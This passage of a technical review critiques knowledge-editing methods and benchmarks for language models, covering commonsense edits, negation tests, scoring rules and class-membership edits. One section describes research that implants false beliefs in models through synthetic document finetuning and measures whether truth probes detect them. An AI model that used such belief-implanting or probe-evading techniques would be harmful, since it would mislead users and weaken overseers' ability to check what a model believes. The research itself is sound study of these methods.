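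*SUIT* (2025) compared models' hidden states before and after editing and found that MEMIT, its successor AlphaEdit and the paper's own method all still generally changed the states at the last token of the entity's name more than those at other tokens. Yan and colleagues try to solve this by adding a small trained module that brings together the keys for different names of the same thing and decides when to apply the edit. The module improved success on reworded and otherwise altered prompts by up to 66.4 percentage points. For a generic, someone would also have to decide which members of the class the module should treat alike.

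### What the PROBE SET scores measure

"Unaffected" means that the model's judgment is unchanged, whether or not it is correct, so the unedited model scores 100% by definition. If GPT-2 XL wrongly accepts "furnishings make color" before the edit, it gets credit for still accepting it afterward and loses credit for rejecting it. Some of these variants are also related to the target. GPT-3's replacements for "noise" included "music" and "laughter", and a good edit should affect those statements, because furnishings that make no noise can't make music either.

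The size of the disturbance also matters for the synonym scores. Because the unrepaired model gets most synonyms wrong, even random changes would help. If a share $a$ of verdicts is correct and an edit reverses each verdict with probability $f$, regardless of content, the new share is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)f.$$

The verb edit on PEP3k changed about 42% of the verdicts on unrelated neighbours. Randomly reversing the verdicts on object synonyms at the same rate would raise their score from 23% to about 46%. The actual score was 71%, so the edit did carry over to object synonyms, but nearly half of the apparent gain could come from a general disturbance of the model's verdicts. For subject synonyms, the actual score was 57%, compared with the 45% expected from random reversals.

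The paraphrases are less reliable than the synonyms. All five of GPT-3's paraphrases of "furnishings make noise" contain "can", as in "furniture can create sound". The original is labeled False, which is correct only if it means that furnishings normally make noise, but a single creaking chair makes the paraphrases true. A model with good common sense would reject the original, accept the paraphrases and score zero on them. Such doubtful items may be especially common in the PROBE SET, because statements that two models both misjudge are more likely than average to have debatable labels.

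A more basic flaw in the scoring of reasons is that every reason is labelled True. A model that accepted everything would score 100%, and any general shift towards answering True raises the score. This makes the jump to 55.66% after early-stopped finetuning on PEP3k hard to interpret. In GPT-2 Large, the same procedure raised the score by less than two points. Adding false reasons, such as "furnishings are living things", would show whether a model had learned to tell good reasons from bad ones or had only become more willing to answer True.

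Some of the reasons are also false. "Inanimate objects cannot make noise" is labeled True, but computers are inanimate, and one variant of the same statement is "computers make noise". A consistent model would have to reject one of the two. Even when the reasons are true, a corrected conclusion doesn't imply any particular explanation. Someone can learn that furnishings make no noise without forming a view about all inanimate objects, so a low score on the reasons is only weak evidence that an edit failed.

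Testing what follows from an edit is fairer than testing what might explain it. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) did this for facts in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*. They extracted rules from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and used them to test edited models on the consequences of each edit. Models edited with popular methods such as ROME and finetuning performed up to 24% worse on these consequences than on the edited facts.

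### How the scoring rule affects comparisons

Even with good test items, how researchers score answers can change which method looks best. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tested this on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with 2,048 examples from each of four factual datasets. They compared MEMIT with LoRA, which finetunes a small addition to the weights, and with two methods that put the new facts into the prompt without changing the weights. One supplies every fact in the batch, and the other retrieves the four most relevant.

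They used three scoring rules. The multiple-choice rule counts a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one. The argmax rule goes through the new answer token by token and checks whether each token is the model's top choice. The generation rule lets the model write freely (20 tokens in the main comparison) and looks for the new answer in the text. These are the results for GPT-J on CounterFact, with 16 edits at a time, as percentages:

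| Scoring rule | MEMIT | LoRA | All facts in prompt | Retrieved facts in prompt | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 86.6 | 68.8 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 61.4 |
| Argmax | 31.2 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| Generation | 46.2 | 44.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 20.0 |

Of the four methods, MEMIT scores highest under multiple choice, lowest under argmax, and above only LoRA under generation. The unedited model also scores 61.4% under multiple choice, although it has not seen any of the new answers. On RippleEdits, another of the datasets, the unedited GPT-J beat every editing method under the generation rule. That dataset includes questions that test whether a model has kept its old knowledge, which an unedited model answers perfectly by design. The unedited model has the same advantage on the unrelated neighbours in the PROBE SET.

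Searching freely generated text for the expected answer can also produce errors. The expected answer for the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" was "Rome". One model's output said that he had worked in the Italian Parliament and later mentioned that he was born in Rome, which the string search counted as a success. In 200 hand-checked examples, a search of the first 24 tokens matched human ratings in 88% to 92% of cases, depending on the dataset, but longer texts produced more false matches.

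Judging plausibility is more like multiple choice than free generation. Gupta and colleagues took whichever of True and False had the higher probability, so when the two are nearly equal, a small shift counts as a full correction. This kind of rule favoured MEMIT over LoRA most strongly in the comparison by Pohl and colleagues. The problem is probably milder for plausibility, because base-finetuning had already taught the models to answer True or False. Reporting how far the probabilities moved would show how many corrections were marginal.

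*Beyond Local Edits* (2026) also argues that the standard tests overstate how well editing methods work. AlphaEdit reached 99.6% efficacy on GPT-2 XL, but it and other strong methods showed clear weaknesses on a new benchmark that varies the internal representations of the edited knowledge.

### Negation and True or False answers

Neither the PROBE SET nor the comparison by Pohl and colleagues includes a negated version of the edited statement. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, made negation their main test. They argue that editing resembles an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Both procedures look for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, and that change need not involve the meaning of the input.

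Liu and colleagues give the example of changing the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They edited models with either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or "... is not English", then asked each model to complete a sentence ending in "is" or "is not". The model should answer "English" only if the edit and the test sentence both contain "not" or both lack it. They applied nine editing methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama-3, edited with MEMIT, produced exactly the target answer.

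| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

On three of the datasets, the edited model usually answered "English" whether or not the edit or the question contained "not". The slot effect helps explain this. "Darrieux" comes before "is not", so the key at her name is the same with or without the negation, and the edited layers add the same vector. Only later processing can account for the negation.

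Not every method collapses on every dataset, however. After an ordinary edit to Llama-3 on Wiki-Counterfact, all nine methods produced the target after "is not" in only 4% to 8% of cases. The rates also depend on the scoring rule. MEMIT's rose from 6.2% to 80.3% when Liu and colleagues instead counted how often the new answer was more probable than the old one.

The study also lacks an unedited control. A model that knows Darrieux's native language is French, and understands negation, should already prefer "English" to "French" after "is not". Without knowing how often the unedited models gave the target answer, we can't tell how much of the failure comes from editing. Language models have trouble with negation even without editing. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models misjudged negated text, and that using AlphaEdit to insert negated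 statements helped only slightly.

A second test by Liu and colleagues asked the edited models whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT's edits on Multi-CounterFact, Llama-3 gave the right completion in 98.2% of cases but judged the statement true in only 64.6%. On MQuAKE, the figures were 96.7% and 32.8%. For Qwen2.5, the Multi-CounterFact figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. Nearly all the methods showed a similar drop. One exception was EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, which scored 38.2% for completion and 74.1% for the verdict on MQuAKE in Qwen2.5.

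These two percentages cover different sets of cases. For the verdicts, Liu and colleagues left out statements that a model had called true both before and after the edit, which removes many easy successes. They also counted only "true" as correct and never asked about statements that the edit should make false, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is French". A model that answered "true" to everything it had previously rejected would therefore get a perfect score. The PROBE SET's reasons have the same weakness, but here a drift towards "true" would raise the scores, so it can't explain why they are low.

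These results matter for MEMIT_CSK because True and False have the same role in its edits as "English" has in the Darrieux edit. After an edit at "furnishings", the key at that word is the same in "furnishings do not make noise", so the edited layers will push this statement towards False too, although the right answer is now True. With an edit at "noise", the words "do not" come before the edited word and could change its key, but perhaps not by much in an early layer. Completions and verdicts could also separate in the opposite direction, with a model that has learned to answer False to "furnishings make noise" still completing "furnishings make" with "noise". Gupta and colleagues did not test either possibility.

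Negation tests for generics would need careful labels. If "furnishings make noise" is false because furnishings are normally silent, then "furnishings do not make noise" is true. But people reject "ducks are female", and "ducks are not female" is also false. A model that answered False to both would be right, but a test that automatically flipped the label for the negated statement would mark the second answer wrong.

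## Editing commonsense written as free text

People usually want a language model to write sentences rather than give True or False verdicts, which have only one correct answer. In *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*, Huang, Wang and colleagues therefore tried to change the sentences a model writes. In the marriage example from their dataset, CKEBench, the edit should make a model write that PersonX wants to "live happily ever after". They conclude that this kind of knowledge is spread over many MLP and attention layers, though their editing results give this conclusion little support. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, had singled out early MLP layers for plausibility judgements.

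### Why a long target breaks the usual tools

Causal tracing relies on the probability of the correct answer, which is the probability of a single word for "Seattle" but the product of all the token probabilities for a longer text. If a model gives each of the 16 tokens in an average CKEBench target a probability of 0.8, the whole text has a probability of 0.028. If noise lowers each token's probability to 0.7, the probability of the whole text falls to 0.003. The total effect is then 0.025, compared with 0.922 in the Space Needle example, so restoring a state can recover very little.

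Taking logarithms would fix the scale, but the same meaning can also be worded in many ways. Restoring a state might lead the model to generate "be happy together forever", which is correct, while the probability of "live happily ever after" stays low. The later words of a set phrase also reveal little about the model's commonsense knowledge. A model will predict "after" following "live happily ever" even when noise is added to the part about getting married.

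Free text also makes editing harder. MEMIT accepts a target of any length, but it searches for one vector at one position, and that vector must make "live" likely first, then "happily", then "ever". The new weights usually reproduce only part of the vector's effect. That may still be enough for a one-word answer, but in a sentence, one wrong word early on changes the context for every later word. Huang and colleagues show examples in which MEMIT failed to produce the target after one edit and after five edits of the same sample. The repeated edits made the model repeat fragments of the target, as one would expect if the vector kept promoting the same words at every step.

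### Tracing with similarity scores

Huang and colleagues call their localization method KLFT, for Knowledge Localization for Free-Text. It has the same three runs as causal tracing. The noise covers all the text before the relation, which in the example is "PersonX about to get married". After restoring one state, the researchers let the model write a continuation, and GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 (8B) each rate how close its meaning is to the target. The contribution of layer $l$ is the average of the two ratings:

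$$P_l = \frac{S_1^{l} + S_2^{l}}{2}.$$

This solves the problem of wording, since "be happy together forever" can now score well. But causal tracing also subtracts the result of the corrupted run, and the description of KLFT doesn't mention this step. If the corrupted model writes something that the judges rate at 0.3, every layer starts from 0.3. The layers still rank in the same order, but the knowledge looks more evenly spread across them than it is.

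The researchers also wanted to separate common sense from facts about particular people, so they replaced "PersonX" with several personal names, traced each version, and kept what the results had in common. If a layer stands out for only one name, it probably contributes information about that name and not about marriage. The researchers describe combining the results as an intersection in the text, but label the outcome "Mean" in the chart. Knowledge that still looks dispersed after an intersection must involve many layers for every name, whereas an average can look dispersed just because different layers stand out for different names.

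Huang and colleagues first traced one fact, that Apple owns Beats Music, and one commonsense sample, about PersonX calling PersonY "solipsist and insolent". For the commonsense sample, they found signs of storage in both the MLP and attention layers, which they contrast with the fixed MLP layers that earlier work reports for facts. They then traced 2,300 samples, 100 for each of the 23 relations, and counted each sample's three highest-scoring layers as its storage location. These were mostly early and middle layers in the MLP, with some elsewhere, and were scattered over most of the network in attention.

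As with plausibility judgements, length could explain part of the contrast, because the noise covers only a few tokens in "Beats Music" but almost the whole prompt in the commonsense sample. Counting the top three layers is also a problem, because it always returns three layers, even when the ratings barely differ. If small variations in the judges' ratings decided which layers came first, the locations would scatter over the network and look like dispersed storage. Running the same procedure on 2,300 facts with equally long subjects would show how much scatter the method produces by itself.

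### Two readings of one similarity measure

Huang and colleagues checked these results by measuring how much each MLP or attention layer changes the information that passes through it, using 1,150 facts and 1,150 commonsense samples. One measure was the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the other, they turned the input and the output into next-word predictions, took the 50 likeliest tokens from each, and calculated the overlap:

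$$\frac{|T_{\text{in}} \cap T_{\text{out}}|}{\min(|T_{\text{in}}|, |T_{\text{out}}|)}.$$

If the two lists share 40 of their 50 tokens, the result is 0.8.

The paper interprets a similarity near zero in two opposite ways. In describing the experiment, it assumes that such a value marks the layers with the greatest effect on the knowledge, but it begins its analysis of the results by stating that the value means a layer is not very helpful for the final prediction. In the MLP layers, the similarity for facts was well above zero in the middle layers and near zero in the others, while for common sense it was near zero only in the early and middle layers. For both, it was near zero in almost all the attention layers. The table shows which layers would be important under each reading.

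| Meaning of a similarity near zero | Facts | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| The layer contributes a lot | MLP layers outside the middle, most attention layers | Early and middle MLP layers, most attention layers |
| The layer contributes little | Middle MLP layers | Later MLP layers |

Huang and colleagues claim that facts are stored in the early and middle MLP layers, and that common sense is stored in those layers and most attention layers. The claim about common sense requires the first reading. But on that reading, the middle MLP layers contribute least to facts, which contradicts both the earlier tracing results and the paper's own account of those results. The first reading also makes attention equally important for both kinds of knowledge, so it does not support a contrast between them. The second reading fits the usual view of facts but reverses the conclusion about common sense.

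### Editing attention as well as MLP layers

The editing method built on these results is DEM, the Dynamics-aware Editing Method. ROME always edits layer 5 of GPT-J, and PMET, a close relative of MEMIT, always edits layers 3 to 8. DEM chooses the layers separately for each prompt:

1. It runs the prompt through the model and computes the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output at the last token.
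2. It selects the three layers with a similarity closest to zero, following the first reading in the table.
3. It searches for vectors that produce the target text when added to the outputs of the selected MLP and attention layers.
4. It changes the output weights of both components with the same closed-form solution as MEMIT, one solution for the MLP and one for attention.

The search in the third step minimizes a weighted sum of two terms:

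$$\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb{P}_{\text{edited}} \,\|\, \mathbb{P}_{\text{original}}\big) + \beta\, \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log \mathbb{P}_{\text{edited}}\,[\,y \mid x_j \oplus p\,].$$

The first term measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. The second is MEMIT's term for making the target $y$ probable after the prompt $p$ with various prefixes $x_j$. Huang and colleagues also vary the personal names in this term.

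The selection rule is a weak guide to where the model uses its knowledge. A layer whose output is perpendicular to its input scores zero, regardless of how large the output is or whether it relates to marriage. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway. The rule also doesn't depend on the target.

Even so, DEM beat the other methods on most measures. The next table shows GPT-4's ratings of how similar the generated text was to the expected text; higher ratings are better.

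| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | No edit | 14.5 | 12.1 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-J (6B) | MEMIT | 45.6 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 21.8 |
| GPT-J (6B) | PMET | 56.8 | 53.3 | 48.8 | 27.9 |
| GPT-J (6B) | DEM | 60.3 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | No edit | 18.7 | 13.5 | 12.3 | 9.2 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | MEMIT | 42.9 | 27.3 | 36.3 | 23.8 |
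| LLaMA-2 (7B) | PMET | 58.7 | 55.9 | 47.3 | 27.7 |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | DEM | 62.2 | 57.3 | 52.9 | 43.4 |

The largest gain is in the last column. Judging by the sample in the paper, the prompts for this score replace "PersonX" with another name, so the score measures whether an edit about people in general also applies to a particular person. This is the closest CKEBench comes to testing whether members of a class inherit a property, although using a personal name doesn't introduce any exceptions.

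The specificity scores are hard to trust. An unedited model would normally score close to 100, but here the unedited GPT-J scores 9.4 and every edit in the table raises the score. The printed sample may explain why. A neighbouring event, in which PersonX breaks something of the enemy's, has the same expected outcome as the edited event, which is that others want "to stop what they're doing". An edit that also affected the neighbouring event would therefore raise the score. If the other samples have the same structure, the metric partly rewards the fault it is supposed to detect.

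### What the ablation implies about storage

Huang and colleagues also switched off one part of DEM at a time in GPT-J.

| Version | Efficacy | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Full DEM | 60.3 | 41.7 |
| No choice of layers for each prompt | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| No attention edits | 58.5 | 40.1 |
| No MLP edits | 18.8 | 9.3 |

DEM's efficacy falls by 1.8 points without attention edits and by 41.5 without MLP edits. (For the commonsense score, the paper lists the drop without attention edits as 0.6, but 41.7 minus 40.1 is 1.6.) Full DEM raises efficacy by 45.8 points from the unedited model's 14.5. Editing only the MLP weights raises it by 44.0 points, 96% of the full gain, and editing only the attention weights raises it by 4.3.

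The paper nevertheless concludes from the 1.8-point difference that the attention layer is "crucial for editing commonsense knowledge". The ablation suggests that it isn't. The difference might not even be real, since a language model gave the ratings and the paper reports no margin of error.

Attention layers may still contain commonsense knowledge. The closed-form solution comes from a theory that MLP layers store keys and values, and it may work poorly on attention weights. The success of the MLP edits also doesn't establish where GPT-J stored any knowledge it already had about weddings, since Hase and colleagues found that edits can succeed in layers that tracing does not identify.

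Choosing layers for each prompt mattered more than editing attention, at least for the commonsense score, where it accounts for 10.2 points. This seems to conflict with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing individual facts hardly helps to choose a layer. But DEM's rule might just favour layers that are good for editing in general. Researchers could test this by editing the three most frequently selected layers for every prompt. If the score stayed near 41.7, the individual choices would not matter.

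### Adding abstractions and new instances

DEM still edits one sample at a time and relies on the edit to spread to related statements. In *ConKE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead write out many related statements and edit them all. They first called this method ConceptEdit, in *CONCEPTEDIT* (2024). The method is unrelated to the dataset of the same name, whose edits are definitions of classes.

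To find errors, Zhang and colleagues first take an event from the training set of AbstractATOMIC, a collection of abstract commonsense statements, and ask the model to supply a relation and an outcome. VERA, a separate model trained to judge whether commonsense statements are plausible, then scores the result from 0 to 1. Anything below 0.5 becomes a candidate for editing.

GPT-4o then expands each candidate in two steps. It first replaces specific things with more general ones (conceptualization), then fills the general statement with new specifics (instantiation). For example, a statement about adopting a kitten could become one about acquiring a pet, and then one about buying a hamster. This produces about 160,000 triples, which Zhang and colleagues edited into Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ChatGLM2-6B and GPT-J using MEMIT, ROME and GRACE. GRACE keeps edits in an external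 memory and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The edited models completed events from the AbstractATOMIC test set, and VERA scored their outputs for plausibility. All three editing methods raised the share of plausible statements, and MEMIT and GRACE did best. Two expert annotators who examined a sample of 200 generations gave higher ratings than VERA did, but they also found that editing improved plausibility. The best edited model also beat its unedited version on five multiple-choice commonsense benchmarks: Abductive NLI, CommonsenseQA, PIQA, SocialIQA and WinoGrande.

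These results depend heavily on VERA, which both selects the errors and grades the corrections. The experts judged only statements that VERA had already passed, so they could catch bad statements it accepted but not good ones it rejected. VERA's training data makes the problem worse. *Vera* (2023) reports that the first stage of training used Atomic2020, a version of the ATOMIC database from which AbstractATOMIC derives, and GenericsKB, a collection of generics. Editing thousands of ATOMIC-style statements into a model could therefore raise the model's VERA scores partly because its statements resemble VERA's training data in style. The second stage included four of the five benchmarks (all but Abductive NLI), but any leak from them would be indirect, because VERA only selects the errors and GPT-4o writes the additional statements.

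Zhang and colleagues ran MEMIT with and without the abstractions to test whether they helped. MEMIT consistently scored higher with them. But conceptualization and instantiation also add many more triples, so the gain might come from the larger number of edits. A fairer control would add the same number of unrelated plausible statements, or rewordings of the original ones.

Generics pose a further problem for this method, because plausibility does not reliably carry over between a class and its subclasses. An automatic pipeline that moves from sparrows to birds and then to new kinds of bird will eventually reach penguins, and it could write "penguins can fly" into the model as a correction. The evaluation does not test for such cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that edits can spread through related concepts in ways that are hard to detect, that successive edits may overwrite one another,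 and that common sense has no stable ground truth because it varies with context and culture.

ConKE also provides little evidence about where common sense is stored, because GRACE performed about as well as MEMIT without changing the original weights. The extra statements can improve a model's output without being stored near its original knowledge.

### Training on generated documents

DEM and ConKE mainly test whether a model writes the desired kind of statement. A model that had internalized a claim should also use it when the prompt doesn't mention it, and defend it when challenged. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call this belief depth and compare three ways of implanting false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each of 24 claims, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true.

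The first method was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote for each claim. The second was AlphaEdit, the successor to MEMIT. AlphaEdit requires short facts, so the researchers split each description into single-sentence edits, such as one that changes the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. The third was synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks, as if the claim were true. The researchers then trained the model being edited on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, which kept it from mentioning the claim in unrelated conversations.

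The cake claim is close to a generic, since it describes how cakes are normally baked, and its tests went far beyond rewording it. For example, the edited model had to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Prompting and document training both affected such answers, but AlphaEdit mostly did not. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent set of beliefs, and it performed poorly for all kinds of claim.

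The two more successful methods, prompting and training on documents, differed in how well the implanted claims withstood challenges. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken the six claims implanted in it.

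Document training was much less reliable for what Slocum and colleagues call egregious claims, which contradict basic world knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model seems to have kept both the implanted claim and its original knowledge, and to have used one or the other depending on the form of the question.

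The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that use a model's hidden states to distinguish true statements from false ones. A standard probe, trained on 200 general-knowledge questions, usually classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false after either prompting or document training. The egregious claims were again the main exception. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 claims that they had not implanted, and trained probes specifically to separate true from false. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The table gives the results for document training.

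| Kind of false claim | Example | Detected by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Most or all |
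| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Most or all |

The probe's ability to detect an edited fact does not prove that the model disbelieves it. The generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe partly relied on such wording.

An edit inserting the claim that birds cannot fly would probably resemble the gravity case, because so much else in the model's training data implies that they can. Most commonsense edits instead correct errors. If a model wrongly classifies "furnishings make noise" as true, the correction should be consistent with the model's other information about furniture, so it need not be as brittle as an edit that inserts an egregious claim. AlphaEdit's results are more worrying for such corrections, because it also did badly with plausible claims.

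A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), combined prompting with document training. The researchers put each claim in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) and trained the model on 200 to 500 documents that treated it as true. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the model still abandoned the belief after several turns of objections. Beliefs held up better after ordinary document training, which used 10,000 documents per claim and left the claim out of the prompt. Either the larger number of documents or the different use of the prompt could explain this result.

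The comparison by Slocum and colleagues cannot establish whether a well-integrated belief needs changes in many parts of the network. Document training outperformed AlphaEdit, but the two methods also received very different material. AlphaEdit was given a list of short facts, while document training used 40,000 documents, and the researchers found that the variety of those documents was a major reason for its success. Training on the same documents while allowing only a few MLP layers to change would separate the effect of the material from the effect of changing more of the network. If the model still adjusted its bakery budgets and held its position in a debate, a deep change in belief would not require a widespread change in weights.

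## Edits to categories, definitions and features

ConKE generates many related statements and edits each one. This would be unnecessary if a model stored facts about dogs in one place and used them for every breed, because a single edit to the class would then apply to all its members. If the model instead stores "barks" separately for Labradors, Chihuahuas and every other breed, an edit to the class should not affect the breeds. Researchers have tested this with three kinds of edit: moving a member to another class, changing the definition of a class, and adding a feature to a class.

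### Moving a member to another class

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) is a benchmark of 976 edits, each of which assigns a member to a new category. It has 41 categories, such as dogs and snakes, in six broad groups (animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments). Each category has four members, and the edits move each member in turn to every other category in its group, but never to another group. A cobra, for example, becomes a dog, a cat, a cow and so on.

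The edit states only the new category, as in "a cobra is a kind of dog". The benchmark then asks about the properties that should follow, such as whether the cobra barks and likes to fetch. There are 183 properties in all. If $p^c$ is the set of properties listed for the old category and $p^{c^*}$ the set for the new one, the properties of the new category fall into two groups:

$$\text{changed: } p^{c^*} \setminus p^{c}, \qquad \text{unchanged: } p^{c^*} \cap p^{c}.$$

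Consistency is accuracy on the properties that an edit should change, and invariance is accuracy on those it should leave unchanged. If an edit reclassifies a Siamese cat as a dog, the animal should keep its fur and four legs (invariance) and start to bark (consistency). The printed lists of dog and snake properties have nothing in common, so a cobra reclassified as a dog should acquire every property on the dog list.

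All the questions are multiple choice. For example, after an edit that changes a Siamese from a cat to a dog, the options for the sound it makes are "bark", "chirp", "meow" and "moo". One wrong option always comes from the old category. Random guessing would get about 25% right.

Powell and colleagues tested finetuning, ROME and in-context editing on Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023. In-context editing puts a sentence such as "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog" before the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

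| Measure | No edit | Finetuning | ROME | In-context | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 3 | 98 | 78 | 100 | – |
| Unchanged properties (invariance) | 78 | 73 | 76 | 91 | 91 |
| Changed properties (consistency) | 14 | 23 | 43 | 47 | 86 |
| Changed properties, common members | 13 | 22 | 40 | 47 | 86 |
| Changed properties, rare members | 15 | 25 | 45 | 48 | 87 |

The unedited model scores below chance on the changed properties because it usually picks the property that was correct before the edit. Finetuning almost always teaches the model the new category, but raises consistency only to chance. The finetuned model apparently favors the old property (e.g. "hiss") less than before, but does not come to favor the new one (e.g. "bark").

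ROME does better than its 43% suggests, because that figure includes the 22% of edits that failed to change the category. If the model kept its original 14% consistency after those failures, its consistency after successful edits was about

$$\frac{0.43 - 0.22 \times 0.14}{0.78} \approx 0.51.$$

When ROME succeeded in making a model classify a cobra as a dog, roughly half of the properties that should have changed did, although the edit mentioned none of them.

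With in-context editing, a sentence in the prompt gave Llama-2 7B the new category. The model could name the category every time, yet it got fewer than half of the changed properties right, so the editing method is only part of the problem. The model was evidently poor at inferring what follows from a change of category, and an edit that supplies only the category is unlikely to do much better than the model's reasoning allows. A stronger model might use the same sentence much more effectively.

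The comparison with people is also a little unfair to the models. The 19 participants, who answered 100 questions each, read instructions to imagine that each thing inherits the properties of its new category, with the example of a parrot that becomes a fish and therefore has scales and swims. The models received no such explanation. The human scores do show that the questions have clear answers, since people's answers matched the benchmark's on 87% of questions even with unfamiliar combinations.

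Rare members were slightly easier to edit than common ones. Their advantage was five percentage points with ROME and one with in-context editing, compared with two in the unedited model. Powell and colleagues call the two groups "typical" and "atypical", but they chose them by popularity, not by how well they represent their category. A partridge, one of the rare birds, is not obviously less birdlike than a canary, one of the common ones. The common names appear about ten times as often as the rare ones in Dolma, a three-trillion-token collection of training text. The differences in editing are too small to support a firm explanation, but training text presumably mentions the Gaboon viper less than the cobra, so a model may have fewer separate associations with the viper that an edit needs to overcome.

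### What a reversed question reveals

Powell and colleagues also reversed the questions, giving the category and asking for a member, as in "One type of dog is a". After ROME's edits, the model answered 10% of the reversed questions correctly, compared with 78% of the original ones. After finetuning, accuracy was 5% on the reversed questions and 98% on the originals.

ROME's failure is another case of the slot effect. Its change at "cobra" takes effect only once that word appears in the text, so it doesn't make the model include cobras when a prompt mentions only dogs.

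In-context editing scored 100% on the reversed questions, including those about properties. People scored lower than this even on questions in the original direction, which are easier. Powell and colleagues suspect the 100% score is meaningless, because the prompt already contains the word "cobra", which makes the model more likely to produce it again.

Word association could also explain part of ROME's success on the original questions. The vector that makes "dog" a likely answer after "cobra" might also favour words that often occur near "dog", including "bark". The model would then choose the right property without treating the cobra as a member of a class. To test this, questions about what a cobra has or does could include wrong answers that are associated with dogs but are not properties of them, such as "leash" or "kennel". If the edited model often chose these, association would be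 the better explanation.

### Changing the definition of a class

A second experiment edits the class and tests whether the change carries over to its members. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) built the ConceptEdit dataset, which is unrelated to ConKE despite that method's former name. It contains 452 classes and 8,767 members from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and definitions from Wikidata, a related database.

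Each edit replaces the definition of one class with that of another. For "military person", one edit makes the model continue "The definition of military person is" with "someone who rides horses in horse racing or steeplechase racing", the definition of a jockey. A second edit uses a definition from a more distant part of the database, "place of any size, in which people live". A model that applies either definition should no longer classify an army officer as a military person.

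Wang and colleagues measure this with a score called Instance Change. They ask the model whether a member belongs to the class, before and after the edit, and count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. For a member $t$, a class $C$ and the same class with its new definition, $C^*$, the score is

$$I_{\text{before}}(t \in C) - I_{\text{after}}(t \in C^*).$$

The result is 1 if the member leaves the class, 0 if the answer stays the same and −1 if the model rejects the member before the edit and accepts it afterwards. The average would be 100% if every edit removed the member. These are the averages, in percent, for definitions taken from a related class:

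| Model | Finetuning | ROME | MEMIT | Definition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 17.70 | 23.01 | 3.32 | 4.42 |
| GPT-J | 19.25 | 14.16 | 13.05 | −18.14 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.66 | 32.74 | 30.75 | 3.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 10.62 | 16.81 | 0.44 |

Even in the best case, with ROME in Llama-2, about two thirds of the members stayed in their original class. Finetuning taught Llama-2 the new definitions better than any other method. The model predicted every token of them correctly, and when it wrote definitions freely, GPT-4 judged 366 of the 452 to be closer to the new meaning than to the old one. Yet only 0.66% of the members left their class, so a model can give a new definition of "publisher" and still classify Victoria University Press as a publisher.

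Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/452, so Wang and colleagues seem to have scored one member for each edit. The dataset has about 19 members per class, and testing all of them would have been more informative. An edit should tend to remove all the members from a class or none of them if the model stores its knowledge of the class in one place, but only some of them if it stores each membership separately.

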